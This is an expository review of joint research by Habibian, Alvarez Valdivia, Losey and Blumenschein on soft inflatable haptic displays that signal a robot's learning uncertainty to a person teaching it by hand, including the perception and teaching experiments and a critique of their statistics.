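# Soheil Habibian's Joint Work on Touch Displays That Show What a Robot Has Learned

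## Why a robot's teacher needs feedback, and who worked on it

In kinesthetic teaching, a person teaches a robot arm a task by physically guiding it through the motion. This takes no programming skill, because the arm itself is the input device. Although the robot records everything the person does, it gives them very little feedback about what it has learned.

Soheil Habibian, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, worked on giving a robot's teacher this feedback with Dylan Losey, also of Virginia Tech, Antonio Alvarez Valdivia and Laura Blumenschein of Purdue University, and several others. Their haptic display, which conveys information through touch, uses soft plastic pouches wrapped around the robot's arm. The pouches inflate where the robot is unsure what to do and deflate where it is confident, so the person guiding the arm by hand can feel the difference.

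*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a person who wants a robot arm to clear a table. One demonstration (a guided run through a task, or part of it) may not be enough, so the person gives several, showing the robot how to close shelves, remove trash and sort objects. At some point they have to judge whether the robot can clear the table alone and, if it can't, what it still needs to learn. If they stop too early, the robot fails at the task, and if they misjudge what it lacks, they spend the next demonstration on motions it can already do.

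A teacher can check what a robot has learned by letting go of the arm and watching. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, call this implicit communication, because the teacher infers what the robot has learned from how it behaves. But a trial run covers only the situations that happen to come up, and a robot that is learning to assemble a chair may break the legs during the trial. Inspecting the learned model is no better, since, as Losey (2025) points out in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, it consists of thousands of numerical weights that nobody could explain to a teacher one by one. The display uses explicit communication, in which the robot sends a signal made to convey what it has learned. To do this, the robot first needs a useful number to send.

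### How a robot can measure what it has not learned

While a person moves the arm, the robot logs pairs: a state *s*, such as the positions of its joints, and the action *a* that the person demonstrated there. From these pairs it has to derive a policy, the learned rule that tells it what to do in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and the letter θ stands for its weights. Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to train one. It adjusts the weights until the policy copies the demonstrated actions as closely as it can, which Habibian and colleagues write as making this sum small:

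L(θ) = Σ ‖π_θ(s) − a‖², over all pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations

Here π_θ(s) is the action the policy proposes in state *s*. The sum penalises errors only in states the teacher visited. In every other state, such as at a drawer the robot was never shown, the network still outputs an action that looks just as definite.

A single policy therefore gives no warning of its own ignorance. Several policies together can. The trick is to train a handful of networks on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, all of them have to fit the same actions and end up close together. Where there are no data, nothing holds them together, and they drift apart. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used the variance of the proposed actions as a measure of doubt, and the display papers cite them for their learning method.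 *CubeDAgger* (2025), which still takes EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, gives the calculation for K policies in terms of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

mean action: ā(s) = (1/K) Σ aₖ(s)

spread: σ(s) = √[ (1/K) Σ (ā(s) − aₖ(s))² ]

Suppose four policies each output a distance, in centimetres, for the gripper to move right. The teacher has demonstrated reaching for a ball many times but has never touched the drawer.

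| | At the ball | At the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Policy 2 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Policy 3 | 5.0 | −5 |
| Policy 4 | 5.1 | −7 |
| Mean action | 5.0 | 1 |
| Spread σ | 0.07 | 7.07 |

At the drawer, the four proposals lie 8, 6, −6 and −8 centimetres from their mean. The squares of these distances add up to 200 and average 50, so the spread is the square root of 50, or about 7.07 centimetres, a hundred times the spread at the ball. The mean action of 1 centimetre looks reasonable, but no policy proposed anything near it, and only the spread reveals this problem.

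Work by Menda and colleagues suggests that the spread does track what a robot has and hasn't seen, although they built it for a different purpose. In their training method, an expert and a half-trained policy share control of a system, and the policy may act only while its doubt, measured by the spread, is low and its action is close to the expert's. They examined the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks and letting the policy act in the same number of states under each condition. The states that passed the doubt condition clustered around those in the training data, while the states that passed the closeness condition were scattered, because a network sometimes picks the right action by luck far from its training data. This is decent evidence that disagreement among the networks measures unfamiliarity, and better evidence than a spot check against the right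 answer would provide. The spread is also practical for a teaching display because nobody has to supply the right answer before it can be computed.

The method also takes little computation. In a side test, Menda and colleagues fitted a wavy curve to eight points and compared the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error band to every estimate. An ensemble of ordinary networks came close to those error bands after 300 rounds of training, while the other neural-network methods in the comparison took 2,400. The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks. For a harder simulation of a running cheetah-like body, they cut the ensemble from ten networks to five to save time, which made the estimate somewhat less accurate.

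The spread measures only how unfamiliar a situation is, however, not whether the robot's behavior is wrong. If a teacher demonstrates the same mistake every time, all the policies will copy it and agree. The method also assumes that the expert has essentially one way of doing the task. A teacher who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right breaks that assumption. Squared error pulls every policy toward the average of the two, so they may agree on a path straight into the obstacle. A slack display therefore indicates that the robot has seen something similar before, but the teacher still has to judge whether it learned the right thing.

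Losey explains that the pouches deflate when the policies output similar actions and inflate when the actions diverge. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues express the robot's uncertainty as a percentage before converting it into air pressure. They do not give the formula that converts the spread of actions into a percentage, so readers can tell that pressure rises with disagreement but not by how much.

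### Why the signal goes on the arm

A number helps the teacher only if they receive it during the demonstration, while their hands are on the robot and their eyes are on the task. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues want feedback that arrives in real time, does not distract the teacher or get in their way, and uses signals that people can easily tell apart.

A computer monitor does well on the last point, since anyone can read a percentage, but the teacher has to look up from the task to read it. Habibian and colleagues also object that a flat screen hides errors in depth and cannot convey force. This matters when the robot has to show a planned motion through space, but it matters little for a single percentage, which loses nothing on a flat screen. For the display papers, then, the main objection to a monitor is that it draws the teacher's attention away from the task.

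Worn devices leave the eyes free and go wherever the person goes. Losey and other colleagues had already tried a wristband that vibrated when the robot needed guidance. But the wearer feels the buzz at the wrist and has to connect it to a problem somewhere along the robot's path. The display papers say only that this separation "potentially" requires extra mental effort. Fingertips would sense the signal better than the wrist because they have the densest touch receptors, but a rigid device on the hand gets in the way of what the hand is doing.

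In kinesthetic teaching, the person's hands are already on the robot's arm, so a display on the arm's surface can reach the fingertips without the person having to wear or look at anything. The display has to be thin and soft enough to wrap around the arm without hindering the demonstration, which is why the project needed soft robotics. Other groups had already put visual signals on a robot's body. They had covered an arm in LED lights to show its status and intentions, and had wrapped air-filled actuators around one to show how heavy a load it was carrying.

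A display on the arm is useless to anyone who teaches from a distance, and air pressure can carry far less detail than a picture. The teacher's hands also have to be where the pouches are, which became important once the researchers moved from one signal to three.

The later experiments tested only part of this argument. The case against worn devices is plausible, but the experiments compared the wrapped display only with a monitor and, in one study, with the same kind of display lying on a table. Losey has since written that his group's studies suggest robot-mounted displays suit this kind of teaching better than worn devices such as augmented reality headsets, but the two display papers he then cites contain no such comparison. Habibian himself later went back to a wristband, paired with augmented reality.

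### Who did what

*Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021) introduced the display. Habibian did not co-author this paper. Alvarez Valdivia, Francesco Fuentes and Blumenschein from Purdue wrote it with Ritish Shailly, Naman Seth and Losey from Virginia Tech. They made it public in November 2021 and published it at the IEEE's soft robotics conference in 2022. The paper includes the table-clearing example, the argument for using the existing contact between person and robot, the display with one signal, and the first experiments on perception and on teaching.

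Habibian first appears as an author on the extended version of July 2022, second of seven. Carly Mendenhall of Purdue also joined, and Seth is no longer listed. *IEEE Transactions on Haptics* published *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* in 2023. The journal paper summarizes the earlier experiments and adds a repeat of the perception experiment with timing, the display with three signals, and two experiments on that display. The opening example was edited to match. In 2021 the teacher wonders which *parts* of the task the robot is still uncertain about, and in 2022 which *features*. A single pressure can mark a stretch of the task where the robot is unsure, but it takes more than one to tell the teacher that the problem is, say, the tool's height and not its angle.

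Blumenschein's laboratory at Purdue works on soft robots, actuators and haptics, while Losey's at Virginia Tech develops learning and control algorithms for robots that interact with people. Purdue ran the studies of what people can feel, and the teaching studies recruited their participants at Virginia Tech. The author list doesn't show who did which work within each laboratory. Habibian is on the algorithmic side, judging by his stated research interests (robot learning, human-robot teams and artificial intelligence), and in Virginia Tech's *Robots collaborating with humans*, a short video from November 2023, he describes the collaboration with Purdue as one on algorithms. He says in the video that robots should be able "to understand the human and to be understood by the human", and gives the examples of a factory worker who teaches a robot to assemble a product and assistive robots for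 people with physical disabilities.

Habibian is the first author of the survey, which he wrote with Alvarez Valdivia, Blumenschein and Losey. They posted it in December 2023, and the *International Journal of Robotics Research* published it in 2024, later assigning it to a 2025 issue. The published title has "survey" in place of "review". In 2025 the other three worked without Habibian and, with Benjamin Christie, presented a modular touch display that users can rearrange.

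In his dissertation, *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Habibian (2024) argues that a robot which learns from people must be able both to derive behaviour from what they do and to tell them what it has derived. He starts with implicit communication. One project divides subtasks between people and robots in a way that encourages the people to take part, drawing on behavioural economics for the biases and expectations that people bring to teams. In another, the robot chooses questions that reveal what it has learned while it asks about the person's preferences. He then turns to explicit communication, using the wrapped display for kinesthetic teaching and extending it with a system that combines augmented reality and touch. Habibian concludes that two-way communication helps robots learn faster and adapt better, and that people find the interaction more intuitive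 and trust it more.

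## The inflatable display and what people can feel through it

### Making the pouches

The wrapped display is made from a flat tube of low-density polyethylene, the thin plastic used in many shopping bags. Early on, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues tried the simplest design, a plain pouch closed at both ends that would be wrapped around the robot's arm and inflated. It filled slowly, and its surface changed so little that people had trouble noticing a change in pressure. Once full, it was also hard to wrap around anything because it resisted bending.

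They solved these problems by using a heat sealer to melt the two layers of plastic together along short, staggered lines. The lines divide the tube into squares 2.54 centimetres (one inch) on a side, with gaps that let air flow between them. When the tube inflates, the squares swell into small cushions while the seals stay flat, so it feels like a grid of bumps. The divided tube holds less air, so it fills faster, and it stays flexible even when full. The researchers expected the bumps to help people detect pressure changes by giving the hand more to explore. They based this on early trials with the plain pouch and reported no measured comparison of smooth and textured versions.

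The grid has to be regular. When the pattern was uneven, some squares cut off the air to others, and the display shrank too much. Even a pouch with a regular grid gets shorter as it fills, so the mountings hold it in place and limit the shortening to about 10%.

The displays on the robot arm all use polyethylene, which barely stretches, so adding air to a full cushion makes it firmer but hardly larger. Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues (2025) switched to a stretchable polyurethane film, which they sealed with a laser cutter, for their later finger-worn modular display in *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer*. They write that the stretch makes the sensation more pronounced.

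### One sleeve or three rings

The first version, from the conference paper written without Habibian, is a sleeve with one signal, meaning one independently controlled air pressure. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues taped three strips of tubing side by side, each about 10 by 41 centimetres, to cover a whole section of a UR-10, an industrial robot arm. A single air line feeds all three strips, so the pressure is the same wherever the teacher grips the sleeve.

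The journal paper adds a narrower design, in which each strip is one square wide and wraps around the arm as a ring. Elastic bands hold three rings side by side, with 1.9 centimetres between them so that the fingers can tell them apart. If each ring has its own pressure regulator, the set carries three signals. The rings can also share one regulator and carry a single signal, an arrangement the researchers used in a perception study and later on the robot.

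| | Sleeve | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Flat width of the tubing | 10.16 cm | 2.54 cm |
| Time to inflate (above 1.5 psi) | 0.86 s | 0.55 s |
| Time from 1 to 3 psi | 0.72 s | 0.38 s |
| Time back down to 1 psi | 0.18 s | 0.12 s |
| Maximum pressure | 3.5 psi | 5 psi |

These pressures are low compared with the roughly 32 psi (pounds per square inch) in a car tyre. One psi is about 6.9 kilopascals. The rings change pressure faster because they hold less air. They also withstand higher pressures because their tubes are narrow, and the tension in an inflated tube's wall increases with both pressure and radius. Above 3.5 psi, the sleeve's sealed edges start to tear and leak.

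The filling time limits how precisely the display can mark a spot along the robot's path. If a teacher moves the arm at a plausible 20 centimetres per second, their hand travels about 14 centimetres while the sleeve goes from 1 to 3 psi, and about 8 centimetres while a ring does. Both empty much faster than they fill, so the teacher gets a sharper signal at the end of a stretch where the robot is unsure than at the start.

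### The smallest difference people notice

The robot can grade its signal only as finely as people can feel differences in pressure. The usual measure is the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference people detect reliably, here in 75% of comparisons. Dividing the JND by the reference pressure gives the Weber fraction, which lets researchers compare devices that work at different pressures.

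The first perception study, also from the conference paper, took place at Purdue with ten people aged 18 to 23. The researchers fastened the sleeve to a plastic pipe as thick as the robot's arm. A curtain hid the sleeve, and the participants wore hearing protection, so they had to rely on touch. In each trial they felt two pressures one after the other and chose the higher one. One was always 2 psi, and the other was 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 2, 2.125, 2.25 or 2.5 psi. Each test pressure came up ten times in random order, for a total of 70 pairs per person. Once the pressure was steady, participants could touch the sleeve for as long as they liked. The researchers didn't tell them whether their answers were right.

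Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the answers:

q = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(P − P₀)))

Here q is the percentage of trials in which people pick the test pressure P as the higher one, P₀ is the reference of 2 psi, and k is the steepness of the curve. When P equals P₀, q is 50, the same as guessing. A large k means that the answers become reliable within a small change in pressure. To find the JND, set q to 75 and solve for the difference between P and P₀:

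1 + e^(−k · JND) = 100/75

e^(−k · JND) = 1/3

JND = ln 3 / k

When the answers of all ten people are pooled, k is 4.678, so the JND is 1.099 / 4.678, or 0.235 psi. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval for k of 3.605 to 5.751, which puts the JND between about 0.19 and 0.30 psi.

They also fitted a curve for each person. The ten individual JNDs average 0.228 psi, slightly below the pooled figure, and dividing that average by 2 psi gives the 11.4% Weber fraction in both papers' abstracts. Individual Weber fractions ranged from 4.9% to 22.2%. The most sensitive participant plays several string instruments, and other sensitive participants play the piano, knit or know American Sign Language. Ten people are too few to show that people with practised hands do better, but it is plausible.

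The pairs in which both pressures were 2 psi had no right answer, so responses to them show whether people favour the first or second pressure when unsure. As a group, people had little bias, choosing the second 55% of the time. But two people chose it 80% of the time, and Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues note in the journal version that these two also had the highest Weber fractions. They suggest that poor sensitivity explains the bias. The bias could also have raised the Weber fractions. Someone who favours the second pressure will sometimes choose it even when it is weaker, which flattens their curve and inflates their JND, so these two people may have a better sense of touch than their scores indicate.

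The sleeve compares well with other devices. The journal paper cites a Weber fraction of 15% from Frediani and Carpi for an air-driven display worn on the fingertip, and 17.7% to 29.9% from Maereg and colleagues for a rigid vibrating one. The comparison is rough because Maereg and colleagues asked people to judge stiffness, not air pressure, but it suggests that soft plastic around a pipe gives about as clear a signal as purpose-built fingertip devices.

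### A repeat with a less flattering result

Teaching time became important in the later experiments, so the journal paper includes a repeat of the study in which participants worked at their own pace on a computer that timed them. The researchers recruited 12 people, but lost two people's data to technical problems and excluded a third person whose answers were no better than guessing. For the remaining nine, the mean JND was 0.310 psi. Their Weber fractions ranged from 5.7% to 33.7%, with a mean of 15.5%.

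Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues call this consistent with the first study. That is statistically fair, because the two averages differ by about 4 percentage points and the standard error of that difference, calculated from their reported spreads, is about 3.4 points. However, the abstract includes only the better number. The average across all participants in both studies, counted equally, is about 13%, which is a more sensible figure to design with.

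Leaving out a participant who guesses is normal when estimating a threshold, but the exclusion matters to anyone who wants to put the display in a factory. One person out of the ten with usable data couldn't tell 2 psi from 2.5, and some workers may have the same difficulty. Everyone in both studies was 23 or younger. Touch gets duller with age, so older workers would probably need larger pressure differences.

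Participants spent an average of 25 seconds touching the sleeve for each pair, about 14 on the first pressure and 11 on the second. They took slightly longer on wrong answers (26.8 seconds) than on right ones (24.6 seconds), presumably because they spent more time on the hard pairs. Slower participants were not more accurate overall.

### How many levels fit on the display

As an illustration, suppose that the Weber fraction is the same everywhere between 1 and 3 psi, the range that the teaching experiments use to show the robot's uncertainty. Each noticeable step then multiplies the pressure by 1 + w, where w is the Weber fraction. The number of steps n that fit into the range follows from (1 + w)ⁿ = 3:

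n = ln 3 / ln(1 + w)

About 10 steps fit at 11.4%, and 7 to 8 fit at 15.5%. Fewer than 4 fit at 33.7%, the figure for the least sensitive of the nine people in the repeat study.

Even these numbers probably overstate how well people can tell pressures apart. The studies measured the JND only around 2 psi, so applying the same fraction at other pressures is an assumption. More importantly, the participants compared two pressures they had just felt. A teacher who feels a single pressure and has to judge whether the robot is 40% or 60% unsure can compare it only with pressures they remember.

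The 2025 finger display suggests how hard that is. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues used only four pressures, about 1, 2, 3 and 4 psi, and participants felt each signal for three seconds before acting on it. The steps were far larger than a JND, but one participant who thought they had "pressure figured out" kept making mistakes and began to doubt it. The researchers chose four levels partly because the valves made that easy, so four is not a measured limit of human touch. Still, a designer who wants teachers to recognise levels on the robot's arm should plan for a handful rather than ten.

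### Telling three signals apart

The three signals can be arranged in a Local layout, where a person feels each one at a different place, or a Global layout, where they feel all three side by side at one place.

To compare the two layouts, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues set up stand-ins for the robot's arm on a table. For Local, they spread three stand-ins over one metre and gave each a set of three rings that shared one pressure. For Global, they used one stand-in with three rings, each at its own pressure. In every trial, two signals were at 2 psi and one was at 2.75 psi, and participants had to identify the odd one as left, centre or right. A screen showed whether each answer was correct. Ten people did 48 trials with each layout, and half of them started with Global. On the robot, the researchers later repeated the Global set of rings at three places along the arm so that teachers could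 grip it where they liked.

The difference of 0.75 psi is more than three times the average JND from the first study. The researchers made it this large because some participants in that study needed a difference almost twice the average. The task therefore mainly tests whether people can locate a clear signal. But the least sensitive person in the repeat study had a JND of 0.674 psi, so 0.75 psi would have been close to the smallest difference they could notice.

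| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.25% | 92.71% |
| Average errors in 48 trials | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Average response time | 15.09 s | 12.12 s |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people did well with both layouts. Local roughly halved the errors but took about three seconds longer, and both differences are statistically significant. The extra time makes sense because participants had to move their hands between displays across a metre of table. Nine of the ten were slower with Local, and some said they wished they could push the displays together.

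In the abstract, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues write that people identify these signals with 94.5% accuracy. That figure matches the average across the two layouts, which differ in accuracy. Someone building the compact version can expect about 93%.

It is less clear why Local was more accurate. The researchers attribute it to the distance between the signals, which is plausible, since neighbouring rings less than two centimetres apart are easy to confuse. But each Local signal also filled three rings, while each Global signal filled only one, and the extra inflated surface could have helped participants as much as the distance did. A fairer test would have used a single ring at each of the three places. The participants wore hearing protection and safety glasses, but the researchers mention no curtain this time, so participants may have been able to see which rings were inflated.

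### From a table to a moving arm

If a teacher had to hold the robot still for 12 seconds to read the display, they would be better off glancing at a monitor. The perception studies probably overstate how long reading it takes, because nobody asked the participants to hurry. In the three-signal study, the measured time also included moving a hand back to the mouse and entering the answer on the computer.

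The real task is also harder in other ways. Participants in the perception studies could explore the pouches freely, with both hands if they wanted, and had nothing else to do. A teacher has to keep hold of the robot arm and push it along the right path, and feels the force of pushing in the same fingertips as the signal. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues expected changes in pressure to be easier to notice than a steady level, which would help the teacher because the pressure on the robot changes while the hand is on the pouch. The perception studies can't confirm this, because participants could touch the display only after the pressure had settled.

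In the published journal version, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues respond to the worry with evidence from their first teaching experiment, which used the one-signal sleeve. They write that the videos, the participants' ratings and the teaching times suggest teachers did not need to stop moving, explore the pouches and then resume. This evidence is indirect but believable for that experiment, because the teachers mostly had to notice whether the sleeve had filled up, and the full range from 1 to 3 psi is almost nine times the average JND. With three signals, teachers also have to work out which pouch has filled, and the reply does not cover that case.

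## Teaching a robot with one touch signal and with three

Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues tested the wrapped display on moving robot arms in two teaching experiments at Virginia Tech. Ten people taught a UR-10 arm three tasks with the one-signal sleeve in the household experiment, which comes from the conference paper written without Habibian. Twelve other people taught a smaller arm with three signals in the welding experiment, which comes from the journal paper he co-authored.

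### Finding the part the robot never saw

Participants guided the arm through three short household tasks. In one, the arm closed a drawer, picked up a ball and dropped it in a basket. In another, it closed a drawer and pulled an empty container off a shelf. In the last, it took a ball from the top of a shelf, put it in the basket and dragged the basket to a marked spot.

Before the trials, the researchers collected five expert demonstrations of each task. They cut out either the first or the last segment and trained the robot on the rest, so its policies disagreed at one end of the task and agreed elsewhere. They converted the resulting uncertainty *u*, in per cent, into air pressure along a straight line:

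pressure = 1 + 2 × (u / 100) psi

A fully confident robot therefore gave 1 psi, which the researchers describe as deflated, and a fully unsure one gave 3 psi. An uncertainty of 75% gave 2.5 psi. The average just noticeable differences from the two perception studies correspond to changes in uncertainty of about 11 and 16 percentage points near the middle of the range. A number on a monitor can show much smaller changes, but this task did not require that precision.

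In one example of the ball-and-basket task, the robot has data on putting the ball in the basket and moving the basket across the table, but none on taking the ball off the shelf. The participant grips the arm and guides it through the whole task. The sleeve is firm while the arm reaches for the ball, then goes slack, so the participant concludes that the robot needs help with the start. In a second demonstration, they guide the arm through that part only.

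Each participant did this nine times, once for every combination of task and feedback. The feedback came from the sleeve around the arm, from a strip of the same inflatable material lying flat on the table, or from a percentage on a monitor in front of them. Comparing the strip with the sleeve separated the effect of touch from the effect of its location. If touch alone were enough, the strip should have worked about as well as the sleeve. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues let people practise first and varied the order of the three types of feedback, so that practice would not favour one of them. Only one participant had physically worked with a robot arm before.

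### Faster teaching, but no better aim than with a screen

The researchers took three measurements from the second demonstration: how long it lasted, how much of it fell inside the segment the robot was unsure about, and how far the robot's uncertainty fell after they retrained it on the new data. They calculated the fall as

Improvement = (U₁ − U₂) / U₁ × 100

where U₁ is the uncertainty before the second demonstration and U₂ the uncertainty after it. A drop from 60% to 45% would be an Improvement of 25%.

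| Measure | Wrapped against flat | Wrapped against screen |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching time | Shorter (p < .05) | Shorter (p < .05) |
| Share of teaching in the right segment | Higher (p < .05) | No clear difference (p = .287) |
| Improvement | Larger (p < .05) | Larger (p < .05) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of feedback had no effect. The wrapped display did better than the flat strip on all three measures, although both used the same material and pressures. That is good evidence that location matters, since people using the flat strip had to take a hand off the robot to feel it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the wrapped display had three strips and the table had only one.

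People aimed their teaching about equally well with the screen and the wrapped display, but the robot's uncertainty fell further with the wrapped display. This surprised Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, who attributed it to pauses. People using the screen often stopped the arm to look up at it, and those stops became part of the demonstration.

This explanation fits behaviour cloning, since a policy that copies the teacher will also copy a pause and learn to stand still at that point. But the researchers support it with pictures of one participant and people's ratings of how distracted they felt. They don't report how many pauses there were in this experiment.

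Another explanation is that people using the screen covered less of the missing segment. The measure of aim is the share of the demonstration that fell in the right place, so someone who retaught only half of the missing segment, and nothing else, would score 100%. Two groups could therefore have equal scores and still leave the robot with different gaps.

Improvement shows that the robot's policies agreed more after teaching, but not that the robot could do the task. The researchers report no trial in which the retrained arm worked alone.

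In the conference paper, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues acknowledge a confound that the shorter journal account omits. Some participants assumed that a robot must know how a task begins, and one asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" Someone who believed this might dismiss a correct signal. The researchers varied the missing segment across tasks and people, which should keep the assumption from favouring one type of feedback, but it still adds noise to a study of ten people. Participants may also have found the gap too easily, because it was always at one end and anyone who noticed the pattern only had to choose between start and finish. The experiment doesn't show how well people can find a short gap in the middle of a task.

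In the survey, people preferred the wrapped display to both alternatives. They rated it more informative, easier to use, more intuitive and less distracting than at least one alternative, but found all three about equally natural. These ratings deserve less weight than the teaching times, because participants could easily guess which device the researchers had built.

### Three signals on a welding task

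For the welding experiment, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues used a Franka Emika arm, which is smaller than the UR-10 and easier to push by hand. Lasers on the end of the arm marked where it was "welding" as the participant guided it across a table to a fixed goal. The three signals stood for the tool's distance from the table edge, its height and its orientation.

During each run, the signals directed the participant's attention to each feature at a different stage. For example, the participant might have to keep the tool low in the first third of the path, then move it to the table edge, and finally correct its angle. The researchers randomised these stages so that participants could not anticipate them.

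All twelve participants first did the task without feedback. They then repeated it with a screen showing three percentages, with the Local layout and with the Global layout. Four people started with each of these three types of feedback. The Local layout put one signal at the end of the arm, one at the middle and one at the base, while the Global layout repeated all three signals at each of those places. The pressures again ran from 1 to 3 psi.

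Improvement has a different meaning in this experiment. It measures how much closer the person's demonstration came to an ideal one, and no longer involves the robot's uncertainty:

e(ξ) = ‖f(ξ) − f(ξ*)‖

Improvement = [e(ξ_initial) − e(ξ)] / e_max × 100

Here ξ is the path of a demonstration, ξ* is the ideal path, and f lists the values of the three features along a path. The error e is the straight-line distance between two such lists. The path ξ_initial is the run without feedback, and e_max is the error of giving no demonstration.

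Suppose the ideal values are (5, 10, 10) in some common unit and an empty demonstration scores (0, 0, 0). The error of the empty demonstration, e_max, is √(25 + 100 + 100) = 15. Without feedback, the person scores (7, 14, 6), which misses the ideal values by 2, 4 and 4, for an error of √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6. With feedback, they score (6, 12, 8), which misses by 1, 2 and 2, for an error of 3. The Improvement is (6 − 3) / 15 × 100, or 20%. The person halved their error, but the score is only 20% because the formula divides by e_max instead of the error without feedback.

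The formula also combines lengths with an angle, so the units affect how much each feature counts, and the researchers do not give their scaling. The run without feedback always came first, so some of the Improvement in every condition may come from practice. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because their order varied.

| Measure | Global against screen | Global against Local |
|---|---|---|
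| Teaching time | Shorter (printed p < .05) | No clear difference (p = .675) |
| Improvement | No clear difference (p = .769) | Higher (p < .01) |
| Rated ability to focus | Higher (p < .05) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Votes for favourite | 8 to 4 | 8 to 0 |

The researchers conclude that the results support their prediction that Global would bring better demonstrations and shorter teaching times. But Global improved demonstrations only compared with Local, and shortened teaching only compared with the screen. They attribute the slower teaching with the screen to people stopping to look at the monitor and think about their next move, and this time they measured idle time.

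None of the twelve people picked Local as their favourite, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they had all chosen at random. The 8 to 4 split between touch and vision is much weaker evidence of a preference, since a fair coin would split twelve votes at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

The focus ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. To measure focus, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues asked people whether they could attend to the feedback without looking up or moving their hands, and whether they had to go out of their way to get it. The screen makes people look up and the Local layout makes them move their hands, so Global was almost certain to get the best focus ratings. The three conditions did not differ detectably on the broader questions of how easy and how intuitive the feedback was.

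### Why the more accurate layout lost

Local had been slightly more accurate on the table, where people's hands were free. On the robot, people also had to guide the arm, and while holding its end they could feel only the signal there. To feel the others, they had to reach for the middle and the base with one hand while guiding the tool with the other. According to Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, people who did not keep checking all three places missed signals and so failed to correct the corresponding features. One participant liked Local least because "it requires repositioning hands to get feedback."

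With the Local layout, the teacher has to search for two of the three signals, much as they would have to look up at a monitor. The Global layout keeps all three within reach of a fixed grip, which more than makes up for the few points of accuracy it lost on the table.

### Two p-values that do not fit

The printed statistics for the welding experiment contain two apparent errors, one in favour of the display and one against it. The researchers compared the three conditions with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It produces a number F, which grows as the differences between conditions become large relative to the remaining scatter. With three conditions and twelve people, F has 2 and 22 degrees of freedom, and the p-value follows from a short formula:

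p = (1 + 2F / 22)⁻¹¹

For teaching time, F is 3.423, so the bracket comes to 1.311. Raising it to the power −11 gives p = .051, but the preprint and the published journal version both print p < .05. The right-hand column below is recalculated from the printed values of F.

| Measure | F(2, 22) | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching time | 3.423 | < .05 | .051 |
| Improvement | 12.707 | < .001 | .0002 |
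| Easy to understand | 1.699 | .206 | .206 |
| Able to focus | 6.266 | < .01 | .007 |
| Easy to distinguish | 1.733 | .215 | .200 |
| Intuitive | 0.081 | .923 | .922 |
| Preference rating | 5.189 | .191 | .014 |

Most rows agree, which suggests the formula matches the analysis. Researchers sometimes correct such tests because the differences between conditions vary unevenly from person to person. The most severe standard correction turns .200 into the printed .215, so it may explain that row. It would raise the value for teaching time to about .09, further from significance. For preference it gives only about .04, so it cannot explain the .191 that Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues print in the preprint, which is most likely a copying error.

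The correction to preference helps the display, because people's ratings did differ between conditions. This fits the vote, in which nobody chose Local. For teaching time, the overall test misses the threshold the researchers chose, although .051 and .049 differ little in practice. They also report a direct comparison in which Global beats the screen at p < .05, but they don't name the test or any correction for multiple comparisons. The time saving with three signals is therefore plausible but needs a larger study.

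The main claim in Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues' abstract is that people give better demonstrations in less time with both one-signal and three-signal feedback than with visual feedback. The household experiment supports this for one signal, if a larger fall in the robot's uncertainty counts as a better demonstration. The welding experiment does not support it for three signals, because demonstrations improved by similar amounts with Global and with the screen, and the evidence that Global was faster is borderline.

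### Neither robot learned during the teaching

In the household experiment, the pouches showed the uncertainty of a robot that had been trained beforehand. The researchers retrained it only after the participants had finished, and without them present. Anyone who retaught the missing segment well therefore could not feel the sleeve soften, and never got to guide the retrained robot through the task.

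The researchers say in their introduction that the experiments show people can use the pressure to judge whether a robot has learned enough to be deployed. Participants did not make that decision in either experiment. In the household trials, the robot always had a gap and the participant always gave two demonstrations, so nobody chose when to stop teaching. The trials do support the researchers' other claim, that people can find the part of a task that still needs teaching.

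The welding experiment was further from real learning. The researchers call the signals uncertainty, but they randomised when each one would indicate a need for help and name no learning algorithm that computed them. They also do not report training a robot on the resulting demonstrations. They tested whether people could read three signals and adjust their movements, and the test would have worked equally well with prompts unrelated to learning.

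The task also gave the signals a clearer meaning than real uncertainty would have. A signal about height meant that the participant should bring the tool to the right height for an ideal path. When a robot is truly unsure about height, the teacher has to supply the right one. The robot's uncertainty might also be moderate for all three features at once, which is harder to read through the fingertips than a request about one feature at a time.

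In the abstract of *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Habibian writes that the wrapped display conveys "representations from the robot's learned behavior" and helps teachers improve different aspects of the robot's learning. The household experiment fits the first part because its signal came from a trained policy. Only the welding experiment had different aspects to improve, but it measured the person's demonstrations, not what a robot learned from them.

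Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues had to tell participants that higher pressure meant more uncertainty, and they list this as a limitation. A short manual would solve that for a single sleeve. With three rings, a new teacher also has to remember which ring stands for height, which for distance and which for angle, while a monitor can print the names.

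## Moving the signal to the wrist and adding augmented reality

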